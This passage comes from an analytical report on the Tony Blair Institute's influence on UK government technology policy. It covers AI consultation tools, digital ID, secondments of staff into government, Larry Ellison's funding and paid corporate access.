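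The comparison may also make the tool look better than it is. The experts seem to have corrected the AI's labels, and people who do that tend to accept some labels they would not have chosen themselves. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. The example in the May 2024 paper came to 26 minutes per response, but that included writing the report, so the true saving is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

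When DSIT announced the results in May 2025, it said it would test the tool further before deciding on a wider rollout. Great Driffield Radio nevertheless headlined its report *AI tool used to test feelings about Botox will be rolled out*. The report repeated the claim that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis and about £20 million a year. Even if that claim is right, the saving is less than a third of the £65.8 million that Iosad and his co-authors had calculated for the same task.

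i.AI closed Redbox as a central product in December 2025, according to Dennen (2026) in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. By then the Department for Business and Trade had developed its own version, and its staff had found a general chat window less useful than tools built for particular jobs. One of the replacements checks documents that officials send to ministers, and another gathers information on companies. Dennen concludes that the most valuable AI tools in government aren't the most general ones. That finding is compatible with TBI's proposed platform, to which departments could add their own specialised tools.

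The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results of its Redbox trial in *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) on 28 September 2026. The trial had run from December 2024 to March 2025. i.AI had closed its own version of Redbox nine months before the results came out, so they were too late to help anyone decide whether to keep the original tool.

Trials of Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial assistant outside the Humphrey set, give a better idea of how much time such software saves. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that 3,549 head-office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day. This is about 4 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, whereas TBI, in its July 2024 study, expected AI to save a fifth of public-sector working time once the state used it fully. Most of the 1,000 staff who tried Copilot at the business department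 saved a little time, especially on writing, but the evaluators found no evidence that the department became more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Newer models can do far more than the ones in these trials.

### Digital ID

Iosad's own role is best documented on digital ID. He told MPs that TBI had argued for one for more than five years, which means it started well before Starmer announced his scheme in late September 2025. Starmer's purpose was narrower than TBI's, which had argued mostly that a digital ID would improve public services. He presented his scheme mainly as a way to curb illegal migration, and by 2029 everyone starting a new job would have to use a digital ID to prove their right to work.

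A rival source was a paper proposing a "BritCard", which Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, had published before the announcement. According to Biometric Update's *UK gov't can still save digital ID plan*, the press widely described that paper as an influence on the government's plan or a reflection of it. Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics, who has advised government on digital identity, told the Home Affairs Committee that BritCard was one of the influences. He pointed out that BritCard would have given the Home Office a record of where and when employers had checked someone's right to work, and that the government's proposals also promised data on those checks.

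#### Iosad's evidence to MPs

Iosad appeared before the committee with Whitley on 18 November. The committee had received more than 3,500 written submissions, and most of those from individuals strongly opposed a mandatory ID. Iosad said TBI did not think digital ID was "a silver bullet for anything", including irregular migration. He argued that it could help by closing a loophole that lets an employer accept a forged paper passport without leaving any record, and by creating a record of checks that would show the authorities which businesses to investigate.

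He criticised the government for defining "mandatory" so vaguely. He thought the benefit came from checking a person's status against data the government already held, and that the employer's method mattered less. An employer could use a government app, a private provider or a physical passport checked against the database. He hoped the government did not intend to make everyone have an app and carry a phone. But he wanted a government app alongside private ones, partly so that people could share proof of eligibility between departments.

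Whitley objected to the record of checks. Once the state had built a way to log every right-to-work check, he argued, it would find good reasons to log others. It might record each time someone proved their age to buy alcohol or cigarettes, and use the data to target health advice. The designers could leave the function out from the start, but if they built it in and switched it off, people would have no assurance that a future government wouldn't switch it back on.

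Iosad agreed that the technical design was crucial, and proposed publishing as much of the code as possible so that sceptical experts could confirm the software was not secretly reporting people's purchases. This is a good response to the fear of hidden surveillance, but it only partly addresses Whitley's objection, because published code cannot stop Parliament from extending a function that everyone knows is there. Iosad's own case for better enforcement also depends on keeping a record of right-to-work checks. A legal limit on what the state may log would address the problem more directly.

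Checking against government data also has risks. Migrants already prove their status online through the eVisa scheme. James Baker of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told the same session that some migrants with the right to work had missed out on job opportunities because they couldn't get the code that proves it. Whitley added that almost six million people in Britain may struggle to prove their identity with the usual documents, and that a rogue employer would ignore the new check. Iosad accepted that inclusion needed careful thought and recommended looking at Australia.

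#### From compulsion to cancellation

The next day the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, defended the plan in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025). He said the requirement would apply only to people taking a new job, and that those unable to use a digital ID would have another route. The Cabinet Office would handle policy and legislation, and GDS would build the technology. He said the government had announced the policy before consulting on it to bring out the issues early.

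Starmer later dropped the compulsory element, including the link to employment checks, but continued to develop a voluntary ID for public services. This brought the policy closer to what Iosad had asked for, but also to what Whitley, the private identity companies and many members of the public had asked for, so the change is poor evidence of Iosad's influence.

The Home Affairs Committee reported in May 2026 that the government had not based its original plan on robust policy work or clear evidence, and that announcing it prematurely had damaged public trust. It said the government had yet to show that it could deliver such a complicated programme. The MPs recommended legislation to stop the ID from being used for new purposes without proper scrutiny. Whitley had a similar concern.

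Iosad told Biometric Update that the government had explained the benefits badly but had started an important debate. He called for a "distinctly British model" and said that the public supports digital ID when people hear practical examples. The committee partly agreed with him. It accepted that a digital ID could improve public services but complained that the government had never said which ones.

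Burnham, who had opposed making the ID compulsory, went further than Starmer and cancelled the whole scheme. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that his spokesperson announced the decision two days before he took office and said right-to-work checks would remain mandatory for employers. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reported that the scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years and that nearly three million people had signed a petition against it. The government said it would put the money towards a tax cut on household electricity bills, although it is unclear whether the Treasury had ever fully funded the scheme.

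Iosad had warned MPs in November that digital ID and the wider reform of government technology could diverge if ministers treated them separately. On 22 July, days after cancelling the digital ID scheme, Burnham's government put digital identity policy and GDS in the same department.

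## Access, funding and the case against TBI's influence

Iosad told the Home Affairs Committee that TBI publishes papers and hopes a government will pick up the ideas. TBI has closer contact with British ministers and officials than he described. Until about a month before he spoke, in November 2025, one of his co-authors was working inside DSIT while on TBI's payroll.

### Staff moves

Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that a TBI employee had claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan during an 11-month secondment to DSIT. openDemocracy (2026), which published the investigation, identified him as Tom Westgarth, who wrote the May 2024 paper with Iosad and David Railton, and said he arrived in November 2024. The plan came out in January 2025, so Westgarth had about two months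 to influence the text, and the claim about his role is his own. The secondment is better documented, because Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, also found that he had joined the small team working on the plan and that TBI had paid him.

Kirsty Innes, who wrote two pieces on education with Iosad, directed TBI's digital government unit and then became director of technology policy at Labour Together. In September 2025 she joined DSIT as a special adviser, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*. A special adviser is a political appointee who has left her old employer, whereas a secondee stays on the old employer's payroll, so her appointment gave TBI a weaker link to government than Westgarth's did. But her earlier work at TBI makes Labour Together a less independent source for the government's digital ID policy than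 it first appears.

In March 2025, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed Laura Gilbert as head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute, an Oxford research body funded by Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. She told MPs that she had left Number 10 in January for the institute's joint programme with TBI, and that her work still included advising DSIT one day a week. ONS, the national statistics office, disclosed that it had taken a secondee from the institute for two years from May 2025.

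Shone reports that TBI hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. This may be a way round British rules meant to stop former officials from using their connections to lobby old colleagues. Faculty, which co-published the May 2024 paper with TBI, also placed someone in DSIT, and the government declined to tell openDemocracy what that person did.

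Secondments are ordinary. ONS took people from NHS England and the New Zealand statistics office in the same period. DSIT was short of technical staff, but that doesn't explain Westgarth's secondment, because he was a policy adviser.

### Meetings and documents

Geoghegan and Bulman used documents released under freedom of information law to trace TBI's contact with ministers. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then science secretary, that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI. He encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute and stressed the importance of the National Data Library. In a May 2025 email, Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and attached what he called its "initial scoping work". The email shows that TBI's thinking on the library's design reached the responsible officials with the minister's backing, although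 TBI didn't originate the library.

The best-documented link between a TBI paper and a government plan is in health, outside Iosad's field. In a May 2024 report, TBI called for a "single front door" to NHS data, and for a host outside the NHS to hold the data under government control. Less than two months after the election, the health department's digital policy chief asked Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, to help design a public consultation on GP data. She then joined a government working group on data and technology for the ten-year NHS plan. The finished plan included a health data research service with a single secure gateway, hosted by the medical charity Wellcome. The case for TBI's influence is stronger here than for any of the AI policies that resemble Iosad's proposals, because TBI published first, the match is close and one of its directors was advising on the plan.

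The Treasury also met TBI, IBM and Faculty in February 2026. Campaigners objected, comparing the situation to foxes and a henhouse, and a minister defended the meeting. The comparison fits IBM and Faculty most directly, because they sell AI to government. Any conflict of interest for TBI would come from its funders.

### The September 2026 conferences

The Tony Blair Institute's *TBI at Party Conferences 2026* (2026) lists 21 events at Labour's conference in Liverpool, 13 of them with a company or another outside body as a named supporter. In *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) counted 14 ministers among the speakers and found that TBI had more events than rival think tanks such as the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) and Demos.

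Several events concerned the state's use of AI. OpenAI supported a conversation between Ryan Wain of TBI and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Google DeepMind supported a panel on "transforming the state in the age of AI", with the minister for health innovation. OpenAI also supported an invitation-only reception where TBI advertised an appearance by Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, whose department handles much of the casework that TBI wants to automate.

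Companies can also pay to join TBI's Global Network for Change. According to internal documents that Amin and Geoghegan obtained, associate membership costs $25,000 a year and higher tiers cost more. The benefits include networking at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". Members include Microsoft, Amazon, BP, Uber and the software company ServiceNow. Uber and ServiceNow supported Liverpool events where ministers spoke, and TBI disclosed their support but not their membership.

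Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee agreed, and recalled a colleague warning against giving that impression. TBI said that it had done nothing improper, did not lobby for members and had a "rigorous independence policy" towards them and its event sponsors. It compared the network to other organisations' use of sponsorship to cover event costs.

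That comparison works for the sponsorship, which is common at party conferences and declared by TBI. It works less well for a membership that offers companies a role in policy programmes, because they are then paying for a say in the research as well as for publicity. *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) followed up by reporting a single unnamed source's claim that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. TBI accused the journalists of a partisan agenda and refused to answer, though it could easily settle the matter by publishing its fees.

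### Who pays for TBI

Ellison's foundation gave TBI more than £52 million in 2023 and had pledged a further £163 million, according to press reports in April 2025. Geoghegan and Bulman put the total donated or pledged since 2021 at £257 million or more. Governments also pay TBI for advice. In 2024 it did paid work for Azerbaijan, which hosted that year's UN climate conference. TBI has also confirmed past donations from Saudi Arabia and the US State Department.

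The accounts for 2024 were still the latest set in late September 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | $145.3 million | $161.3 million |
| Operating expenses | $152.8 million | $163 million |
| Deficit before tax | $7.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Net assets at year end | $37.4 million | $33.1 million |

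Blair takes no pay and is the company's only member. TBI says its "diversified funding model" strengthens its independence, and it has described Ellison as one of many major funders.

The sums make that hard to accept as a full answer. At 2023 exchange rates, £52 million was about $65 million. If TBI counted the whole gift as income that year, the gift made up roughly 45 per cent of turnover. It was also nearly twice TBI's net assets at the end of 2024, so TBI would have to find another large donor or shrink quickly if Ellison stopped giving. In that position, TBI doesn't need instructions from Ellison to be aware of his interests.

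The British think tanks Policy Exchange and IPPR each had an income of £4.3 million in 2023–24. TBI's turnover was about 27 times as large, although much of it pays for advisory work abroad that the other two don't do.

### Whether donors shape the conclusions

Geoghegan, Bulman and their colleagues interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously. Some had left because of Ellison's influence. They described joint retreats with Oracle, shared calls to look for opportunities, and a culture in which the answer was always more technology. Awo Ablo sat on the boards of both TBI and Oracle. The share of countries to which TBI offered technology-related support rose from one in five in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022, just as the large donations began. Two employees recalled that someone had started removing the passages on risk from their draft report.

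Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist and a contributor to the May 2024 paper, has said there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". Ringfencing means TBI can spend a gift only on an agreed purpose, but a donor who chooses that purpose still decides which parts of the organisation grow.

TBI's better defence is that, by Iosad's account, it was already arguing for digital ID before the large donations began in 2021. Blair's enthusiasm for technology appears sincere, though Geoghegan and Bulman treat his sincerity as irrelevant. A donor doesn't need to change the views of an organisation that already agrees with him. His money can make those views much more prominent than others, and the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that the money changed the findings of a particular British paper is much weaker, because the staff's account of missing passages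 on risk doesn't identify the report.

### Whether TBI's access crowds out others

A think tank with an income of £4.3 million can publish ideas, but it would struggle to fund an 11-month secondment to government. In *Secondment* (2025), a written answer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a minister said the department had taken no secondees since July 2024 from the Institute of Economic Affairs, Policy Exchange, the Adam Smith Institute or Labour Together. Westgarth was in the department at the time. The question covered only those four bodies, so the answer doesn't prove that only TBI had someone there.

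In its defence, the government says it deals with a "wide range of stakeholders" and publishes details of ministers' meetings every quarter. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises the prime minister, recommended that these records also cover informal meetings, including those at party conferences. Ian Blackford, a member of the commission, said he had no objection to sponsored fringe events, but that paying for access was wrong.

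TBI has a stronger reply than either of these, based on events since July. Burnham cancelled digital ID, which TBI had spent years promoting, and two months later 14 of his ministers appeared on its conference platforms. Ministers can clearly give TBI access without agreeing with it. But critics who complain of crowding out are concerned with who gets a hearing at all, and TBI's defeat on one policy doesn't address that concern.

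### Whether the agenda favours suppliers

Faculty sells AI to the public sector, so it had an obvious commercial interest in the May 2024 paper it published with TBI, which urged the government to buy and use much more AI. The paper also relied on Faculty for some of its most striking results, though Faculty's name was on the cover, so readers could at least discount the paper's claims accordingly. Since Labour took office, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million with the education department and £4.5 million with the housing department, according to openDemocracy. Neither department is DSIT, where Faculty placed its employee, and there is no evidence that the paper or the placement helped Faculty win the contracts.

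Oracle's interest is less visible. The company has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. The May 2024 paper lists Oracle among the cloud suppliers the government should bargain with, which would, if anything, cost the company money. A TBI paper of August 2024 on the NHS is better evidence for the critics. It found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system that Oracle runs, and called a platform from Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option". Both judgements may be right, but a reader would want to know who funds TBI.

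Geoghegan and Bulman also point out that TBI wanted to link data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, all of which are Oracle clients. This is weak evidence, because Oracle has had hundreds of government contracts and almost any plan for linking public data would involve some of its customers. They give more weight to a shared word. In February 2025 Ellison told a Dubai audience that NHS data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later TBI's paper on the National Data Library used the same word. But this is a very common complaint about government data, and two weeks is a short time to commission and write a paper.

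TBI says that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" or for any other technology provider, and that the choice of supplier belongs to governments. But Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued that TBI was asking the NHS to outsource to TBI's "buddies" instead of pressing for the health service to develop its own skills. This criticism is less fair to Iosad's paper, which asked for more specialists on the government's staff and better pay for them. The paper's "Bezos mandate", which would open government systems to one another, could also reduce lock-in, where a customer can't afford to leave a supplier. Former TBI staff feared that poorer countries using Oracle's cloud services would be locked in. Rwanda, a long-standing TBI client, complained in a 2021 tender about the very high cost of Oracle licences and support.

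Shearer and Davies, in the political journal *Renewal*, put TBI's £40 billion estimate in the context of large technology companies' market power. They cited sceptics who suspected that the industry was promising benefits from AI largely to buy time, and a Goldman Sachs analyst who had seen no transformative use for generative AI in its first 18 months. That scepticism about the technology now looks mistaken, but Shearer and Davies's concern about market power holds up better, because a government has more to lose by depending on a few suppliers as AI becomes more useful.

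### Harm to workers and claimants

TBI has been fairly open about jobs, since its July 2024 workforce study tied the savings to job cuts. Iosad's May paper is easier to fault because it presents AI mostly as help for overworked staff, with a lot about the tedious work that might disappear and little about whose jobs might go with it.

For people who claim benefits, the danger is a wrong decision that is hard to challenge. The paper's safeguards, such as earned autonomy and a right to reasons, are substantial but apply mainly to individual decisions. Richard Pope, who worked on Universal Credit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the benefit's designers had introduced transparency too late. He wanted outside groups to be able to see how a service works and how it changes. A letter of reasons lets a claimant contest one refusal, but only someone who can see the whole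 system would notice that it repeatedly refuses the same kind of person.

### Which charges concern Iosad

The complaints about Ellison's money, Oracle, the corporate network and ministerial access are about TBI as an organisation. Geoghegan and Bulman don't name Iosad, and he doesn't appear in the programme for the 2026 conferences, which took place after he had left. Much of the staff testimony comes from TBI's advisory work in Africa. Iosad had some connection to TBI's work abroad, since he told MPs that his team covered both British and global policy and tried to share expertise across borders, but that isn't evidence that he sold anything for Oracle.

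The May 2024 paper is the evidence that bears most directly on Iosad. As its first-named author, he shares responsibility for relying on results from a company that stood to gain from the paper's recommendations, and for a headline figure that left out the costs. Westgarth, who was later seconded, and Innes, who was appointed, had both written with him before gaining positions in government, but this doesn't show that either took his proposals along or that he had any part in arranging the moves.
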